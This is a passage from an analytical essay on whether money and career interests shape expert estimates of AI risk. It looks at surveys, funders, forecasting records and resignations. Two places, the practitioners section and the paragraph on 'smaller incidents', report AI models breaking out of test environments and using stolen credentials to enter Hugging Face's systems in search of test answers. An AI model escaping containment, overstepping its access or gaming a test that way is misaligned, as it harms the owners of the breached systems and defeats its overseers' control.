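Part of the difference may be a selection effect, because a company that has already tested a drug in the laboratory will pay for a large trial only if it expects success. That explanation works less well for research on whether a product is harmful, which is closer to the question about AI. Cochrane found only four papers comparing results on harms, too few to tell whether sponsorship mattered. But *Addressing social media platforms’ influence on academic research* cites a review of studies on sugary drinks, in which most industry-sponsored studies found no effect on weight or diabetes and nearly all independent studies found an effect.

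Funding from charities may also matter. *Randomised trials in context* describes a study of 546 drug trials, in which outcomes were favourable in 85% of trials with an industry sponsor, 72% with a non-profit sponsor and 50% with a government sponsor. Some of the non-profit trials also had industry money. Among those that didn't, 62% had favourable outcomes, which is still above the government figure. Charities don't profit from selling a drug, but they may hope it works, or choose more promising drugs to test.

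A small study can easily miss an effect of this size. *Association between funding source, methodological quality and research outcomes* found no significant link between funding and conclusions in 67 trials of infant formula. Yet 80% of the 40 industry-sponsored trials reached a positive conclusion, compared with 64% of the 11 that had other sponsors. The ratio is 1.26, almost the same as Cochrane's figure for results.

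### Company money in universities

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) compares technology companies to the tobacco industry, which spent decades funding academics.

Abdalla and Abdalla searched the websites and CVs of 267 computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley for money from 14 companies, including Google, Facebook and OpenAI. Of the 149 professors whose funding they could determine, 77 (52%) had received a grant or award from at least one of the companies, and 84% had a financial tie of any kind, including doctoral fellowships and internships.

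The 52% leaves out 118 professors who had published too little information about their funding. If none of them had taken company money, the share would be 29%, and if all of them had, it would be 73%. Among professors who had published on the ethics of AI, 58% had direct company funding, the same share as among all professors working on AI, so companies don't seem to have singled out the ethicists.

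The study counts professors' ties to companies but doesn't compare the opinions of professors with and without them. Abdalla and Abdalla say they can't prove that the companies intend to influence academics. They cite leaked documents in which Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone", but those instructions were for employees, not professors with grants.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) reports that five of the seventeen people who wrote an article calling for more evidence before strict AI regulation had company affiliations that the article didn't disclose. One was Meta's vice president of AI research. Readers should have known about these affiliations, but a single article can't show whether people with such ties are more likely to oppose regulation.

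Research on social media provides better evidence, and it suggests that company money is associated with which questions researchers study. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 papers in leading journals. About half had at least one author with recent ties to Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, and fewer than half of those papers disclosed them. Ties were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on the dynamics of the platforms. This pattern resembles the food industry's interest in exercise research, but the study can't show that the money caused it.

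AI companies could influence the debate through their choice of what to fund, without changing anybody's risk estimate. If they paid for a hundred projects on making chatbots more accurate and none on whether to build superintelligence, academics would know more about the first subject and have less to say about the second. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, 2025) analysed about 49,800 papers from ten AI conferences and found that industry-funded papers are cited more often and increasingly cite one another.

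### Donors who worry about AI

Donors in the effective altruism movement fund much AI safety research. Forlini traces the movement to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. Effective altruists try to work out which causes do the most good per dollar, and many have concluded that preventing an AI catastrophe is one of them.

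Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. Recent grants include $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, more than $70 million over two years for the safety laboratory Redwood Research, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress.

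In the same announcement, Coefficient Giving warns that transformative AI may arrive soon and that the world isn't ready. Applicants therefore know what it believes before they apply. It can choose people who already share its concerns, so it doesn't need to ask anyone for an alarming result.

*Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* argues that everyone has convictions and past experiences, but that a commercial sponsor's money amplifies one set of interests across many researchers. A donor who fears human extinction has a conviction rather than a commercial interest. But a donor who spends $1 billion a year can also amplify a conviction, and the grants are income for the researchers who receive them.

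Other foundations have different priorities. *Humanity AI's First $18M* (Griffin, 2026) describes a $500 million fund that ten foundations set up in 2025 to pay for public-interest work on AI over five years. One of its first grants was $3 million for a programme on AI and civic life. Comparing its grantees with Coefficient Giving's would show whether the two groups estimate risk differently, though each fund presumably attracts applicants who already agree with its priorities.

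The most controversial grants paid for people in government. In October 2023 Politico reported in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The Horizon Institute for Public Service placed the first group, for which Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million in 2022. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that the network's focus on extinction would distract lawmakers from bias, misinformation and other present harms.

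Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said it didn't screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risk or direct them to particular offices. However, an Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 said the programme would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, though it also said that it valued ideological diversity and didn't expect any particular worldview. This supports the suspicion that the fellowship attracted people who were already concerned, but it isn't evidence that the fellowship changed their minds.

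Think tanks also received large sums. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology got $55 million before its 2019 launch and another $42 million in 2021. A spokesperson said the centre kept complete control over its research and that some of its researchers emphasised present harms. Outsiders could check this by comparing the topics and conclusions of its public research with those of similar centres that have other funders.

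Philanthropic money and company money aren't fully separate. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz took part in a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021. He told Politico that any returns would go to philanthropy. The Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) announces that part of the gains is already promised to malaria prevention.

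More money of this kind is coming. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that Anthropic has pledged 5% of its shares to charity and that its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on how much those companies are worth. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how badly a crash in AI shares would hurt safety funding and suspects that Moskovitz and another large donor, Jaan Tallinn, are heavily exposed to one.

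The direction of any bias is harder to predict when safety grants come from shares in an AI company. A researcher funded by Anthropic shares may benefit if people think AI is dangerous, but not if governments respond by shutting Anthropic down. That could encourage the view that the risk is high and that careful companies should keep building.

### Did funders shape the AI Impacts survey?

AI Impacts, whose 2023 survey found a median extinction estimate of 5%, has received money from Open Philanthropy and Effective Altruism Funds. Scientific American reports that some researchers thought these links had influenced the survey's questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the survey and declined to take part. He objected that respondents had to assume, for some questions, that somebody will build a machine better than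 humans at every task. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it, because the survey asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen.

Katja Grace, who led the survey, replies in the AI Impacts FAQ that her team had little reason to please funders because money for such work was easy to find. Much of the budget also went to paying respondents, to reduce bias in who answered. This is a good answer to a charge of deliberate manipulation, but it is less convincing about unconscious influence, since the money may have been easy to find because donors liked the questions.

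The survey holds up fairly well against the complaint about who answered. The median is still 5% among respondents who had given the subject no more than a little thought.

Sceptics who refused to take part, as Dietterich did, could also have distorted the result. Grace thinks it possible but unlikely that about 10% of non-respondents stayed away because of their opinions, a figure suggested by a tiny informal poll. If that 10% had all put the chance of the worst long-run outcome below 5%, and the other non-respondents had answered like the respondents, the share of answers below 5% would have risen from 42% to 47%, so the median would still have been at least 5%.

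Bias in the questions is harder to test for. Grace's team tried the questions out on volunteers who thought aloud as they answered, and randomly assigned respondents to several versions. Half of the respondents answered a question about everyday risks, such as misinformation, before the survey mentioned extinction. But every respondent saw a question that named extinction, so these checks can't show what people would have said if the survey hadn't mentioned it. The UCL survey, which asked an open question, recorded far less worry about existential risk.

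That contrast shows that the choice of question matters, but not that a donor influenced the choice. Sound methods don't rule out such influence, because company-sponsored studies in medicine also passed most of the standard checks. To test how much the answers depend on who writes the questions, critics such as Dietterich could write half the questions for the next survey, and the organisers could randomly assign each respondent to one half. This wouldn't show whether Grace's team would have written different questions in 2023 with a different funder, and nobody can rerun that survey to find out.

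Open Philanthropy has also paid for research with less alarming results. It funded a study by Karger and colleagues, according to the study's title page, in which economists forecast only modest growth from AI. Open Philanthropy says it gave no money specifically for the 2022 persuasion tournament, where superforecasters thought extinction from AI very unlikely. But two months after the tournament ended, it recommended $6.3 million for the organisers' future research. A funder that wanted only alarming estimates would have been unlikely to choose these projects. Its influence on the questions is easier to see, since Karger and colleagues asked every participant to consider rapid AI progress.

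### What people at safety organisations estimate

People who work on AI risk give much higher estimates than AI researchers in general. In May 2021 Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a charity that studies long-term AI risk, sent a survey to about 117 people at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and similar places. He asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them wanted. The median of the 44 replies was 30%, and the mean was about 40%.

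That outcome is much broader than extinction. One respondent pointed out that it could include a future that is far better than the present but could have been better still. Answers also varied widely, with one person giving 2% and another 96%. Bensinger had predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five of the organisations would see more than a 10% chance of a similar loss because researchers failed to solve AI safety problems. Only 11 of the 19 such researchers who responded (58%) gave an answer above 10% to the closest question in his survey.

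A newer survey covers attendees of the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields. In February 2026, 59 of them estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 from any cause. The median was 25% and the mean was 34%. The middle half of the answers ranged from 14% to 50%.

These people's careers depend on the danger being important, and either selection or bias from funding or career interest would produce high estimates like theirs. The lowest answer at the summit was 5%, the median among AI researchers in 2023. People who think the risk is 1% probably have little reason to make a career of preventing it, or to attend.

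Selection alone could create an even larger gap. Suppose 600 researchers put the risk at 2%, 300 put it at 10% and 100 put it at 40%. If 6 from the first group, 30 from the second and 50 from the third go into AI safety, the median estimate will be 40% in the safety field and 2% among all 1,000 researchers.

Answers at the summit ranged from 5% to 95%. A shared interest in alarm might raise everyone's estimate, but it can't explain why two people who both work on preventing catastrophe disagree by 90 percentage points.

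### The missing study

No published study appears to test whether individual risk estimates vary with funding source. Most existing surveys can't be used to test this because they didn't record who funded their respondents. Saeri and colleagues group their 272 experts by type of employer but not by funder. Field collected no personal information, and the ERA Fellowship, a Cambridge programme, both supported his study and supplied most of the safety researchers in his sample.

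The closest substitute for direct evidence is a study of scientists' use of AI, not their views of its risks. *Open Science, Closed Models* (2026) analyses roughly 106,000 papers and finds that publicly funded ones were about 6 percentage points more likely to use AI models. Funding source explained only 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points of the variation in the outcomes studied, less than year or field did. Funding could matter more for opinions about danger, where the evidence is less clear, but these results show that a detectable effect can still be small.

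Anyone studying whether funding predicts risk estimates would struggle to find researchers without financial ties to large technology companies. Of the 33 AI ethics professors whose financial history Abdalla and Abdalla could determine, 32 had received money from such a company at some point. A useful study would therefore have to record how much each person received, from whom and how recently, not just whether they were funded.

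A study comparing researchers with and without safety grants would need about 360 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference in their average estimates. This assumes that estimates vary as much among researchers generally as they did in the summit answers, which had a standard deviation of about 24 points.

Even with a large survey, it would be hard to separate the effect of a grant from the reasons for applying for it. Funders could do this more easily. Coefficient Giving could ask all applicants for a risk estimate, hide the answers from the people who decide on grants, and ask again two years later. If applicants who narrowly won a grant became more worried than those who narrowly missed one, the funding would be a likely cause, though the two years the winners spent learning about AI risk could also explain the difference.

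## What economists, officials and media commentators say

Most economists, government officials and newspaper columnists don't work for AI companies, and few live on grants from donors who fear AI. AI researchers often have ties to one or the other, so these outsiders are a useful comparison. If salaries and grants caused most of the disagreement about AI risk, the outsiders should disagree with one another much less than AI researchers do.

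Media commentators are harder to study than AI researchers. AI Impacts could email people who had published at certain conferences, but there is no list of pundits to sample from. Columnists choose their own subjects, so one who finds talk of extinction silly may never write about it. They also seldom state probabilities. A columnist who calls AI extremely dangerous might mean a 2% chance of disaster or a 40% one.

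### A survey of national security practitioners

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey of national security practitioners and policymakers that the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, ran between April and July 2026. The institute invited 350 people through its professional networks and their contacts, and 111 took part. Of these, 87% had worked for the US government, with a median of ten years' service. Participants included former under secretaries, retired generals and senior White House staff. The Forecasting Research Institute helped with the survey, and its representative Bridget Williams said it had found this group very difficult to reach in the past (Mauro, 2026, *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*).

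The table shows their main risk estimates. The 40% figure comes from the Institute for Security and Technology's press release *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026).

| Event | Answers |
|---|---|
| AI operates outside human control within ten years | Median 33%; middle half of answers from 15% to 75% |
| AI causes a catastrophe that kills over 10 million people before 2050 | 40% of respondents gave it at least a 5% chance, and 26% at least 10% |
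| AI causes human extinction within 50 years | Most respondents gave it less than a 1% chance |

A typical respondent gave AI about a one-in-three chance of escaping human control within a decade, but almost no chance of wiping out humanity within five years. Those answers are easier to reconcile if "outside human control" includes small accidents. Tkeshelashvili uses "loss of control" for incidents in the summer of 2026 in which AI models broke out of their tests and acted on real computer systems. By that definition, AI escaped human control within weeks of the survey's close. But the press release describes something much worse, AI operating beyond human control "with no way to regain it". Respondents may have had either meaning in mind, which could help explain why their answers differed so much.

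The practitioners seem no more alarmed than AI specialists about mass death. Their median estimate for a catastrophe that kills 10 million people by 2050 was below 5%. The AI experts on the LEAP panel gave medians of 1% to 5%, depending on how fast AI improves, for an event that kills about 800 million people by the same date. If the two groups agreed, the practitioners' figure should be clearly higher, because any event that kills 800 million people also kills 10 million. On extinction, the practitioners were closer to the superforecasters in the 2022 persuasion tournament (0.38% by 2100) than to its AI specialists (3%). Security agencies can ask for more money when threats look larger, but that incentive doesn't seem to have produced unusually high estimates here.

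The survey's headline result is weaker than it sounds. The institute announced that a majority of national security experts put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they would accept for the sake of American leadership in AI. That majority is 61% of the 56 people who gave definite answers to both questions, or about 34 of the 111 respondents. Some of those 34 chose the same range for both answers, and only 45% of the 56 clearly put the risk above the level they would accept. At the launch event, Tkeshelashvili said respondents were "very confident" that AI would operate outside human control within ten years, but their median estimate was 33%, so a typical respondent thought it twice as likely not to happen.

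Some respondents may also not have been used to thinking in probabilities. When asked in the survey for an early, a middle and a late date for the arrival of very advanced AI, 19 of the 111 gave dates in an impossible order.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues give the risk estimates for the whole group, not separately for serving officials, retired officers and outside experts. They write that opinions about AI's greatest opportunities differed by profession, but they give no figures. A comparison between people with and without government experience would be unreliable, since only about 14 respondents had none. Comparing people who had served in the Defense Department with those who had served in the State Department would work better. These were 47% and 36% of the respondents with government experience, though some had served in both.

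The institute releases only aggregated answers, to protect respondents. In its account of the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, MIT Sloan claims that this practice also limits how much individual interests can influence results. Anonymity may well make officials more candid. But if most of a group shares a bias, the average will contain it, and readers who see only the average can't detect it.

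Few of the respondents build AI, but 85% work on its risks and opportunities as part of their job, so they were not disinterested either. Recruitment through the institute's contacts probably favoured people who already thought the subject important. The survey also had support from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

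Their profession shows more clearly in which dangers they chose than in how large they thought the dangers were. When choosing the top three threats, 72% of them included hostile use of AI, for example to make biological or cyber weapons, while 39% included people gradually handing over decisions to AI. Someone who has spent a career watching hostile states will naturally think first about how those states could use a new tool, and this is at least as likely to come from training as from self-interest.

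Security experts may be more worried about AI's role in bioweapons than people who build AI. Of the 25 respondents who answered questions about chemical and biological weapons, 70% expected AI to raise the risk of bioweapons meaningfully within three years. Melissa Hopkins of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security said at the launch event that this was more agreement than she usually found among people who build biological AI models or have laboratory experience. Builders have an interest in playing down the danger, but people who have worked in a laboratory also know how hard it is to grow and store a pathogen. Hopkins was comparing a small survey with her own conversations, so testing the difference would require asking both groups the same question.

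### Officials who depend on company claims

Many respondents worried that the government can't check what AI companies tell it. One called policymakers "poorly equipped to separate promotional hype from technical reality". Another warned that companies could use officials' ignorance to shape policy in favour of profit. The researchers sorted these written comments with the help of language models, and the report doesn't include a count of how many people made this complaint.

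If they are right, a financial interest can affect the opinions of people who don't share it. An official with no shares, grant or job offer from an AI company may still hold the company's view if the company is the only source of information. Several respondents complained that companies exaggerate what their models can do. Believing those exaggerations may make an official fear AI more, while believing a company's account of its safety testing may make the official fear it less.

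This also weakens the comparison between insiders and outsiders. If officials and company staff give similar estimates, the officials may have reached theirs independently or learned them from the companies. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues' respondents wanted the government to be able to test AI systems itself, which would help to show which had happened.

### What economists have been asked

The Clark Center at the University of Chicago's business school polls fixed panels, which avoids the problem of sampling pundits. It regularly polls more than 80 economists in the United States and Europe, according to its *US Economic Experts Panel*. It publishes their votes by name, so anyone can compare an economist's opinion with their employer or past statements. It also polls a separate panel of finance professors.

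The Clark Center has asked its economists whether AI will raise growth, reduce the earnings of skilled workers, increase inequality and strengthen dominant companies. It has also asked about unemployment, antitrust investigations and the EU's AI Act. None of these questions concerns extinction or loss of control. It came closest when it asked its European panel whether AI is likely to create deep challenges for society, in areas that include crime and warfare, "that will be difficult to anticipate, plan for, and contain". An economist could agree with that without worrying about extinction or loss of control, for example because they were concerned about fake videos before an election.

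Clark Center's *AI Risks* (2026), a September column on the extinction debate, opens with the warnings from Anthropic's staff and explains p(doom), but most of it concerns overvalued shares and the risk that a fall in AI investment would damage the whole economy. The Center also polled its finance panel on whether the AI boom has exposed the economy to "a single concentrated source of tail risk", meaning the risk of an unlikely but very bad outcome, in this case a financial one. The poll is listed in Clark Center's *Finance Panel*.

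Financial officials define AI risk in a similar way. InvestmentNews' *Global finance leaders warned that AI poses systemic risk to markets* reports that Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, wrote to G20 finance ministers in August 2026 that frontier AI was among the most pressing emerging risks to the financial system. His concerns included cyberattacks and the concentration of investment in AI. Bailey's job is to warn about banks and markets, so his warning doesn't show whether he thinks AI could cause human extinction.

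We can't infer economists' views on AI's dangers from their views on its effect on growth. In the Clark Center's *AI and Growth*, 46% of the American panel, weighted by confidence, agreed that AI would substantially raise income growth over the next ten years, 47% were uncertain and 8% disagreed. Daron Acemoglu of MIT, who disagreed, still worries about AI's harms. He has told the Center that developers' huge investments may need to slow down so that AI can develop in a more socially useful direction.

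The American panel came closest to judging those harms in Clark Center's *Regulating AI*, a poll on whether potential harms from AI are better assessed by putting products on the market than by trying to slow research and implementation. Eight economists agreed, 11 disagreed and 17 were uncertain. David Autor of MIT objected that companies shouldn't release every dangerous product first and assess its risks afterwards. Steven Kaplan of Chicago thought experimentation would happen whatever the rules. Robert Shimer, also of Chicago, was uncertain because slowing AI in the United States might let another country take the lead.

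These 36 people are all academic economists, so a difference in occupational exposure can't explain much of their disagreement. Their universities fit the votes better:

| | Agreed | Uncertain | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT and Harvard | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Chicago and Stanford | 4 | 5 | 2 |

Chicago has long had a reputation for trusting markets, so self-selection and the influence of colleagues are plausible explanations. But the pattern may be chance, since it appears only when the 21 votes are sorted by university. One of the four Chicago and Stanford economists who agreed rated his confidence at 1, while others on the panel gave scores as high as 10. A vote against relying on the market to reveal AI's harms also isn't an estimate of how likely a catastrophe is.

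### What press commentary can show

The largest group of economists was undecided, but newspaper readers would rarely see their views, because editors have little use for a column by someone who hasn't made up their mind. If only the economists who took a side had written columns, readers would have seen 11 against 8 and might have concluded that the profession was split into two camps. Clark Center's *A New Kind of AI Worry* reports that an even higher share of the finance panel, 61% (again weighted by confidence), was uncertain whether an AI-driven productivity boom would reduce the share prices of companies with many white-collar staff.

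Researchers can study commentary more systematically with content analysis. They might draw articles at random from a fixed set of newspapers, then have two readers independently record each speaker's profession, employer and opinion on each harm separately. If the two readers often disagree, the categories are too vague to use.

Even a careful count of articles would partly measure whom reporters choose to quote. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), for example, gives risk estimates from Yampolskiy, Musk, Amodei and Hinton, along with LeCun's view that any such number is a wild guess. All five are AI scientists or executives. A tally of such articles would reveal a lot about what prominent people in AI say but very little about what journalists believe. To learn that, researchers would need to survey the staff of particular newspapers, including staff who never write about AI.

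### Writers as a test case

Journalists are well suited to a study of whether employers' interests influence judgments of AI risk, because they do similar work for employers with different stakes in AI. Most of the job is reading, interviewing and writing, so it is highly exposed to AI wherever they work. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for training AI on its articles. News Corp, which owns The Wall Street Journal, agreed in May 2024 to license its content to OpenAI. If an employer's stake influenced its writers, the two papers' coverage of AI should differ after those dates in ways it didn't before.

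It is less clear which publisher has a financial reason to make AI sound more dangerous. The New York Times gains if a court rules that AI companies copied its work unlawfully, but the ruling doesn't depend on whether AI might kill anyone. The Times also earns money from AI, because it has licensed articles to Amazon for use in it. News Corp gains if OpenAI stays in business and keeps paying it. These interests give writers more reason to take a position on copyright than on extinction.

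Writers with similar exposure still differ widely. Seymour and Serazio treat warnings of extinction as advertising, while Scott Alexander, who also writes for a living, thinks that theory is false. In Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026), business journalists say they "aren't tech experts" and ask how Anthropic's lawyers would word the end of civilisation in a document for investors. Their specialism determined which question they asked, but it didn't commit them to a view on whether the warnings are right.

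Commentators with money at stake are no easier to interpret. In *The AI revolution is here. Will the economy survive the transition?*, Michael Burry, Jack Clark and others debate whether AI justifies the money companies are spending on it. Burry, an investor famous for predicting the 2008 mortgage crisis, is sceptical, and his fund had bet against the chip maker Nvidia. Clark co-founded the AI company Anthropic. Each has a financial interest in one answer, but Burry presumably made his bet because he was already sceptical.

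Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who also took part in that debate, would have put superintelligence most of a decade away. In November he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, mainly because it had advanced so quickly in mathematics. He had the same highly exposed job before and after, so his exposure can't explain the change.

Later that month, the researcher Ege Erdil gave 2040 as his median date for full automation. Erdil had co-founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work, and Patel was one of its early investors. Their forecasts differed considerably even though both had a stake in the company, and Erdil's was the slower one. Both were predicting how fast AI will improve, not how dangerous it will be.

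## Do track records and costly actions reveal bias?

People can give the same survey answer out of honest judgement, self-deception or salesmanship. Past forecasts help separate these, because a group biased by its interests should keep making mistakes that favour them. Sacrifices help too, since someone who gives up money to issue a warning probably believes it.

### Whose forecasts were too slow

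Everyone who forecasts AI is often wrong, so errors alone don't show bias. If company leaders talk up AI to please investors, they should repeatedly predict progress too early, and if academics play it down to avoid ridicule, they should repeatedly predict it too late. An unbiased forecaster errs in each direction about equally often, so the chance that ten independent forecasts would all be too late is about 1 in 1,000.

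In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were mostly too optimistic, but only slightly. Anyone who had assumed that what the leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months would have done well.

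| Who made the forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Todd | AI scores 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd | AI scores 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Superforecasters | OpenAI and Anthropic have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
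| AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 | AI solves a major open problem in mathematics around 2054 | September 2026 |

The leaders' errors favored their interests, as critics of AI hype would expect, but the people with the least at stake made larger errors. Superforecasters earn nothing from slow progress, and most of the public have no professional reputation to protect, so something else must explain most of their errors. They probably knew less about AI, or relied too much on how slowly the world usually changes.

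Executives' records look worse if we count only their boldest predictions. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) covers the loudest public predictions, and four of the five it had settled by August were misses. They included Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code by then. The loudest predictions tend to be the most extreme, so these results tell us little about executives' ordinary forecasts. Amodei's miss roughly fits Todd's rule. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's internal code, though other companies may be far behind.

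Todd's results are weaker evidence of bias than the number of misses suggests, because the misses weren't independent. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether a recent acceleration in AI would continue. Forecasters who guessed that it wouldn't then underestimated AI's progress in mathematics and programming as well as its revenue, which is closer to one mistake than to ten. Todd also has a stake in the verdict, because he argued in March 2025 that human-level AI might well arrive by 2030, which many readers dismissed as company hype. But he also marks his own forecasts as too slow, including the 7% chance he gave AI of solving a major mathematics problem by the end of 2027.

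Forecasters did better in other checks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey whose median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, when the actual result was 40.7%. The worst miss was on Cybench, a hacking test, where the median was 20 points too low. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* looks back at 352 AI researchers who predicted in 2016 when AI would reach 32 milestones, and judges their overall view of progress "just right". If professional caution makes AI researchers underestimate AI, it should have done so in 2016 too. Most of the forecasters Todd scored were also right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic growth or employment.

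### The tournament four years later

The Forecasting Research Institute has also checked its 2022 tournament, in which AI specialists gave extinction a much higher probability than superforecasters did. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. Four of those were about AI tests, including when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. Superforecasters had given the actual outcomes of these four questions an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts had given them 24.6%.

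Both groups were too slow about AI, but they were too fast about green technology:

| Outcome in 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Experts' median | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about hydrogen and carbon capture. If experts are simply more enthusiastic about technology, they will look well informed whenever a technology advances quickly. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts working in their own fields were almost equally accurate, and neither group beat a formula that extended the current trend.

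These records suggest that people close to AI know more about its progress, but they don't show that those people have better judgment in general. They also count against treating superforecasters as a neutral standard for measuring other people's bias, since superforecasters underestimated AI progress even though nobody was paying them to make low forecasts.

### Why accuracy about progress does not establish accuracy about catastrophe

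An estimate of extinction risk multiplies the chance that very powerful AI arrives by the chance that it then kills everyone. Suppose a sceptic puts the first at 30% and the second at 1%, for an overall risk of 0.3%, while a worried specialist puts them at 90% and 20%, for 18%. If recent progress persuades the sceptic to accept the specialist's 90%, the sceptic's overall estimate triples to 0.9%, which is still a twentieth of the specialist's. The remaining gap comes from their disagreement about whether such AI would kill everyone, and the track record on mathematics tests is not evidence about that.

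The institute looked for a link between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-term risk. The correlations were all close to zero, so the most accurate forecasters were not clearly more or less worried than the least accurate. This was not a strong test, because it used only 38 questions, many of them about energy or weapons. More questions come due in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then have affirmed that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

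Waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens is a poor way to test people's forecasts of AI risk. Someone who puts the chance of an AI disaster at 5% a year, which is a very high estimate, would still see a 77% chance of five years without one. Someone who thinks the danger is negligible would put that chance near 100%. Five years without a disaster would therefore be only weak evidence for the second view over the first, and if a disaster did happen, there might be no survivors to compare the forecasts.

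Smaller incidents could provide more information. In July 2026 two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and used stolen credentials to enter the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they were looking for the answers to a test. People who had long warned that AI would break rules to reach a goal could count this in their favour. Sceptics could point out that Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion without help. Neither side can claim much credit unless it gave a probability for such an event beforehand.

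### What a costly action can show

Nobody can yet score forecasts of extinction, but we can ask whether the people making them believe what they say. How far a warning should persuade us of that depends on how often people who aren't convinced would give it too:

odds afterwards = odds before × (chance of a warning if convinced ÷ chance of a warning if not convinced)

Suppose a listener thinks there is a one-in-three chance, or odds of 1 to 2, that a speaker is really convinced AI is dangerous. If the speaker would give a warning about AI 80% of the time when convinced and 40% of the time when not, hearing it doubles the odds to 1 to 1, or 50%. If an unconvinced speaker would give the warning only 10% of the time, hearing it multiplies the original odds by eight, to 4 to 1, or 80%.

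A warning that might help sell shares is closer to the first case, and one that costs the speaker a fortune is closer to the second. The cost matters because it deters people who don't mean what they say. An action that is painful for sincere people would reveal nothing if insincere people were just as willing to take it.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 after four months, two months before he could keep any of his shares in the company. He told Axios he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". His post announcing the resignation had more than 115 million views by the next day.

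The timing of Coxon's departure is the most informative detail, because someone who was merely tired of the job would have had good reason to stay another eight weeks. Coxon also said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, which would be an odd thing to volunteer if he wanted revenge. He complained that pressure to race would make companies cut corners later.

He still had a financial stake because he kept his shares in OpenAI, where he had worked before. He stood to gain from his warning if frightening talk raises the value of AI companies, and to lose if it leads to strict regulation. A famous resignation can also bring attention, speaking invitations and a new career. These rewards make it somewhat more likely that an unconvinced person would do the same, but few people deciding whether to give up their shares would expect to get 115 million views.

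Other people who resigned over safety had less to lose. Axios notes that several researchers, particularly from Google, left after years of work and presumably after their shares had vested. Giving up a further $2 million matters much less to someone with $50 million than to someone with a mortgage and no savings, so the same sacrifice is weaker evidence when a rich person makes it. Rising share prices could also lead to more resignations without making anyone more afraid, because more staff could afford to act on long-held fears.

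### Signing a statement and staying in the job

Six weeks before resigning, Coxon signed *Pacing the Frontier*, the July statement that asked the US government to help develop ways to pace AI development. Many colleagues who stayed also signed it. A copy of the signature list from the first day has 1,134 names, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The total passed 1,200 within a day and reached 1,324 by 2 August, according to Willison (2026).

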